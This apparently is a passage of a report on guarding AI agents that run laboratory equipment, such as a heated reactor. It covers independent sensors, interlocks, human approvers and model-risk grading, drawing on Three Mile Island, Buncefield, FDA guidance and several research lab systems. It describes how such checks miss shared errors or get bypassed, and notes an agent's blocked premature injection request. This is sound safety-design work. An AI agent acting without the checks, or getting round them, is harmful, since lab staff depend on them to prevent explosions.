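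People should set the grades in advance, because an agent that is wrong about the state of the experiment will also misjudge the danger. The agent in the example would have graded its action as heating a half-full reactor. The laboratory can sometimes lower the grade by changing the action, for instance by trying the reaction with 2 mL behind a shield.

### How much evidence a decision needs

ASME's V&V 40 standard, written for computer models of medical devices, grades the risk of basing a decision on a model's prediction. This model risk combines model influence, which is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how serious the harm would be if the decision were wrong. A higher model risk calls for stronger evidence from verification and validation.

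The same reasoning works for a simulation that predicts the reactor's highest pressure. The grades in this table are illustrative.

| | A wrong decision would spoil a sample | A wrong decision could burst the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Other evidence supports the decision | Low risk | Medium risk |
| The decision depends on the simulation alone | Medium risk | High risk |

A pressure switch that cuts off the heater reduces the simulation's influence, because safety no longer depends on the prediction alone, though a burst would be just as serious. The laboratory can accept somewhat weaker evidence for the simulation, but it also needs evidence that the switch works.

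In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied a similar approach to AI models in draft guidance for drug companies, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry*, the draft sets out seven steps, based on model risk, for judging whether a model's output is credible for a specific "context of use". A company therefore has to state what the model is for before anyone can decide how much evidence the model needs.

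FDA does not appear to have finalised the guidance by October 2026, and R&D World's *Bridging the gap between AI innovation and compliance* still describes it as a draft. The guidance covers information that supports regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, so it doesn't set rules for laboratory agents in general. *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, a set of ten joint principles from FDA and its European counterpart, also includes a risk-based approach and a clear context of use.

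In August 2026, FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that FDA's paper grades a device by how independently it acts and by the consequence of relying on a wrong output. The paper is not guidance and does not commit FDA to anything, but its grading also suits agents that control equipment. If an agent can switch on a heater without any other check, its output has the greatest possible influence on what happens next.

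### The check on the reactor, step by step

The laboratory can write down the whole check for the reactor before the campaign begins. The empty vessel weighs 1,200 g, and 1 mL of solution weighs about 1 g.

| Step | Entry for the reactor |
|---|---|
| Name the physical condition that must hold | The reactor contains at most 70 mL of liquid |
| Measure it with a separate sensor | A load cell, an electronic scale under the reactor, which the agent can read but not adjust |
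| Compare before acting | Expected weight 1,250 g; upper limit 1,270 g; actual reading 1,295 g |
| Stop safely on disagreement or missing data | Leave the heater off and call a person |
| Measure the outcome afterwards | Record temperature and pressure during heating, and pressure again after cooling |

The condition needs a number that a sensor can check, and "the reactor is ready" is too vague. The agent should submit its expected weight before it can see the reading, so that it can't adjust the expectation to match. Ordinary code can then compare the two.

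That code should compare the reading with both the limit and the expected weight. A reading of 1,262 g would be below the limit, but it would mean the reactor contained 12 g of something the agent did not know about. If the pump and scale have a combined error of at most 3 g, the heater should stay off until someone explains the difference.

A missing or outdated reading should also block the heater. A sensor stuck at a plausible value is harder to detect, so the code should confirm that the weight rose by about 50 g while the pump ran. Simulating the action beforehand, as many laboratories do, cannot replace this step, because the simulation would start from the agent's own figure of 50 mL.

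The safe way to stop depends on the stage. Before heating, leaving the heater off is enough. Once a reaction produces its own heat, cutting all the power could stop the stirrer and the cooling water and make the reactor hotter, so the system should turn off the heater and keep stirring and cooling.

The scale's reading cannot show whether the liquid is water or another liquid of the same density, or whether a reaction will release gas. A separate pressure switch should therefore cut the heater's power at, say, 10 bar. It needs its own relay, because the heater may be overheating because its normal relay has stuck. If the switch fails too, a bursting disc, a thin metal plate that gives way at a set pressure, can release the contents through a vent without power or software.

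After the reactor cools to 25 °C, its pressure should return to about 1 bar. If it stays at 3 bar, the reaction has probably produced gas. Opening the reactor would be dangerous, and the agent's account of the chemistry is wrong.

Chemical plants have used separate protection of this kind for decades. IEC 61511, the international standard for protective instruments in the process industries, treats the sensor, the decision logic and the valve or switch as one safety system. It calls for this system to be separate enough from the ordinary controls that a fault in them does not disable it. A second sensor would therefore add little protection if it could stop an action only through the agent's own software.

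### Three Mile Island: a light that showed a command

In the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened correctly when the pressure in the cooling system rose but failed to close when it fell. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, not whether the valve had closed. The operators took it to mean that the valve was shut, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

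The President's Commission also found that the plant had installed that light because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier. But the plant connected it to the valve's command signal instead of the valve itself. A robot's log has the same weakness, so a laboratory that relies on a valve needs a position switch on it or a flow meter downstream.

The operators also misinterpreted a high water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system. They feared that the whole system was filling up, so they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. But water was leaving through the open valve, and much of the core was uncovered for long periods. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the supply running.

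A sensor can be accurate and outside the agent's control but still measure the wrong thing. For example, a thermometer in the heating block may read 150 °C while the liquid in the reactor is at 190 °C because the reaction is producing heat. The thermometer used to protect the reactor has to be in the liquid.

More information would not necessarily have helped the operators. They missed other signs of the open valve, more than 100 alarms sounded early in the accident, and the printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind. This is a reason for laboratories to have a program compare the few measurements that determine whether an action is safe, and stop unsafe actions automatically, instead of adding more numbers to a screen.

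### Buncefield: two safeguards that did not work

The Buncefield fuel depot in England had a safety switch separate from its tank gauge, the kind of protection that Three Mile Island lacked for its valve. Both the switch and the gauge failed, and on 11 December 2005 a tank overflowed with petrol and the vapour exploded. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the UK regulators' report on the accident, explains how they failed.

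Tank 912 could hold 6 million litres. Its gauge stuck at 3:05 in the morning while petrol was still flowing in. The tank's three alarms, set at increasing levels, all used that gauge's reading, so none could sound. The tank began to overflow at 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time it exploded, just after 6:00. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days.

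A simple calculation could have exposed the stuck gauge. Petrol was arriving at about 550 cubic metres an hour for most of that period. If none left the tank, the volume should have risen by almost 1,400 cubic metres between 3:05 and 5:37, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity. The display showed no change over that time, but the supervisors could not see the flow rate of that pipeline.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that the gauge system could compare a tank's intended and actual movements and raise an alarm, but staff had not set this up correctly for Tank 912. The Competent Authority attributes a similar alarm to later versions of the system. On either account, the supervisors had no working comparison that night.

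The tank's last protection was a switch, independent of the gauge, that should have closed the pipeline valves when the petrol reached it. Staff tested the switch by moving a lever. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever in its working position afterwards, because the switch could not operate if the lever dropped. The firm that installed the switch seems to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and left it off, so each test could leave the switch disabled.

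The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months. Nobody identified the cause, and the operations manager did not know how often it stuck. According to the Competent Authority, the site depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was disabled. The supervisors' screen also had an emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and some supervisors did not know this.

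The regulators concluded that overfill protection should be independent of normal monitoring and should not rely on an operator responding to an alarm. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board conducted a separate inquiry, and its *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) began with a systematic assessment of how reliable each protective system needs to be.

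Regular tests matter because a failed sensor can look the same as a working one that has detected no problem. Suppose a load cell fails without any visible sign once in 1,000 days on average. If the laboratory tests it every 20 days, a fault will go unnoticed for about 10 days, so the load cell will not be working about 1% of the time. With a test every 200 days, this rises to about 9%. The laboratory should test the whole chain by putting a known weight on the scale and confirming that the heater loses power, then check that everything is back in its working position.

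### How much a separate check reduces failures

Suppose the agent's picture of the world is wrong in 1 action out of 100, and the wrong picture always causes a failure unless the check stops it. If the check misses 1 error in 100, independently of the agent, the failure rate is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Some errors may affect both the agent and the check, however. If someone resets the scale to the empty weight while 45 mL is still in the reactor, it will read 1,250 g after the pump adds 50 mL. This agrees with the agent, because the forgotten liquid has misled both. If 10% of the agent's errors defeat the check in this way, the rate becomes

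0.01 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.00109, or about 1 in 920

| Agent's errors that always defeat the check | Share of its other errors that the check misses | Failures in 10,000 actions | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 2 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 10.9 | 1 in 920 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 10.1 | 1 in 990 |

Without the check, there would be 100 failures, so the imperfect check prevents 89. A scale ten times as reliable would barely change the result while 10% of errors still defeat it. The laboratory would gain much more by preventing anyone from resetting the scale during a campaign or by adding a level sensor that works on a different physical principle.

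These rates are assumptions, and a laboratory has to estimate its own. It can plant errors, such as leaving a known amount of harmless liquid in the reactor with the heater disconnected, and count how many the check catches. If it plants only errors that the check's designers anticipated, it will overestimate how many errors the check catches.

### What false stops cost

A check will also stop some actions that were safe. If it wrongly stops 2% of them, then over 10,000 actions, of which 9,900 are sound, it causes

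9,900 × 0.02 = 198 false stops

With 10% of errors shared, the check also makes 89 correct stops, so fewer than a third of all stops are correct. If each false stop takes half an hour to resolve, the total is 99 hours, or 67 minutes for each of the 89 failures prevented. The check is worthwhile if a typical failure wastes more than 67 minutes of work, which is obviously true of a burst reactor but not of a spilled vial of water.

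Frequent false stops also tempt people to work around the check. At Buncefield, supervisors sometimes dealt with the sticking gauge by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, which cleared the symptom without fixing the fault. A laboratory that widens its tolerance from 3 g to 50 g will have fewer false stops but will also miss the 45 g of forgotten liquid. It should find out why the readings disagree before changing the tolerance.

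Process plants often use three sensors and stop when at least two call for it. If each sensor independently gives a false stop 2% of the time and misses 1% of errors, this arrangement gives

false stops = 3 × 0.02² − 2 × 0.02³ = 0.12%

missed errors = 3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³ = 0.03%

False stops would fall from 198 to about 12. But if 10% of the agent's errors go undetected by all three sensors, the failure rate is still about 1 in 1,000. For example, three scales under one reactor would all correctly weigh liquid left inside by mistake, but they would all be wrong if someone reset them together.

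### What a human approver can add

Having a person approve each dangerous action seems simpler than installing sensors, and FDA already expects human review in drug manufacturing. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes an April warning letter in which FDA told a manufacturer that an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI agent's output. FDA had not settled how much review is enough, a question the article raises.

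An approver can know things that no record contains. The chemist who stopped yesterday's run may remember that liquid was left in the reactor, or look inside before it is sealed. People can also ask whether an experiment is worth doing. *Safe-SDL* (2026) points out that traditional laboratory safety rules assume a person is present who can use judgement and intervene. An approver at a desk in another building provides less of that protection.

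An approver who sees only the agent's summary will see 50 mL, 6 bar and a 20 bar limit. Approving the action is reasonable on that information, but the reactor still bursts. The approver has added a second judgement but no new information about the reactor.

Suppose 100 of an agent's 10,000 actions are wrong, 80 because of wrong data and 20 because of bad reasoning. An approver who sees only the agent's data and catches 90% of the reasoning errors stops 18 of them. The remaining 82 give a failure rate of about 1 in 120. If the approver also sees independent readings and catches 90% of the data errors, only 10 wrong actions remain, or 1 in 1,000.

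The warning-letter case shows that a reviewer who learns the rules from the system under review cannot notice when it leaves one out. According to Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts*, the manufacturer had used AI to write specifications, procedures and control records. When inspectors found gaps in its process validation, company representatives allegedly said they had not known about the requirements because the AI had not flagged them.

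Approvers' attention is also limited. Approving 10,000 actions at two minutes each would take 333 hours, and because 99 out of every 100 would be sound, people may well start approving by habit. A laboratory can reserve approval for the few actions with the highest grade, show the approver the raw sensor reading, and ask for the approver's estimate of the reactor's contents before revealing the agent's.

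Human approval works best alongside an automatic check. A program compares the measured weight with the limit every time, and the person considers what the sensors don't measure, such as whether the label on the solvent bottle is right. The approver should not be able to override a failed pressure check with the same click that approves a routine run.

### What laboratories do now

Many systems restrict which commands an agent may send, but fewer check the agent's information about the experiment against a separate measurement before it acts. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the University of Toronto that chose which reaction mixtures to inject into a chemical analysis instrument. A researcher approved limits on the method, injection volume and number of injections, then enabled the agent to act within them.

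The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests. One was an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had enabled the agent. Others were duplicate requests, clashes with another user of the instrument, and a request to a full queue. These checks tested permission and availability, not whether a well on the sample plate contained liquid. Two of the 28 wells gave no usable data, and the agent flagged both as possible failed transfers after seeing the results.

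Detecting an empty well after an injection is reasonable when the error wastes only a few minutes, but detecting a problem afterwards would be too late for a sealed reactor. Liu and colleagues note that their checks do not assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous. They also did not use the emergency stop during the physical campaign, so its reliability there is unknown. About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher asked for every well to be measured, and someone raised the injection limit from 20 to 30. They edited the campaign record directly because the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign. If people can change a limit without approval, it protects against the agent but does not prevent mistakes by people in a hurry.

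*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, Duke University, 2026) describes a system in which an agent writes control programs for an experiment on trapped ions. No command can reach the equipment without an authorisation token, which is valid only for that exact command, so the agent cannot get one program approved and then run another. The system issues a token if the program stays within preset limits for each device when simulated, and a person has to authorise sensitive actions. These checks do not show that the real equipment is in the state the simulation assumes.

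*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes VERID, a system with a similar gate. Before execution, a digital twin checks container volumes, clearances, stirring speeds and chemical compatibility. It could reject a plan to put 120 mL in a 100 mL vessel. But if the twin had no record of 45 mL left in the reactor from an earlier run, it would accept a plan that did not allow for that liquid. After the run, people can compare the code with video and the recorded state of each well, which could reveal the mistake.

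Interlocks on the machine come closer to industrial practice. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an agent operates a machine that builds mirrors from thin layers of material. The control software enforces the same interlocks whether a command comes from the agent or from an operator's panel, and a person must authorise any new pair of materials. Because the interlocks do not model how the layers form, the researchers judge the finished coating separately. They have not tested the safety controls against deliberate attempts to break them.

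| System | Check before acting | Error that could pass the check |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto chemical analysis | Permission, approved limits and instrument availability | An empty well |
| Duke trapped ions | Simulation within device limits, or a person's approval | Equipment in a different state from the simulation |
| VERID | Physical and chemical limits in a digital twin | Liquid missing from the records |
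| Mirror coating | Machine interlocks; a person's approval for some changes | A wrong coating made within the machine's limits |

Human supervision remains common. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite a study of deployed agents in which most ran only a few steps before a person intervened. PNNL, which aims to use autonomy in every experiment within five years, is building checkpoints where scientists confirm that an agent's actions or conclusions are sound before work continues. The lab also uses digital twins to design and calibrate experiments before running them on physical equipment.

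PNNL's announcement does not specify what the scientists see at these checkpoints. If they see a scale reading or a camera image that the agent did not produce, they could notice the liquid left in the reactor. If they see only the agent's plan and a simulation based on its records, they would probably approve the heating.
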